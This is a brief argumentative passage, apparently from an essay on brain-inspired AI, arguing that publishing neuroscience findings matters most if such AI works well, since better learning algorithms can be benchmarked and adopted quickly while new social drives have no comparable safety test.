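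This objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that brain science has nothing to offer engineers. If recent findings about the brain seldom improve AI, publishing more of them carries little risk. The danger is greatest if brain-inspired AI starts to work well. The order of discoveries would then matter a great deal, because companies could quickly test a better learning algorithm on their existing benchmarks and adopt it, but would have no comparable test for whether a new set of social drives was safe.
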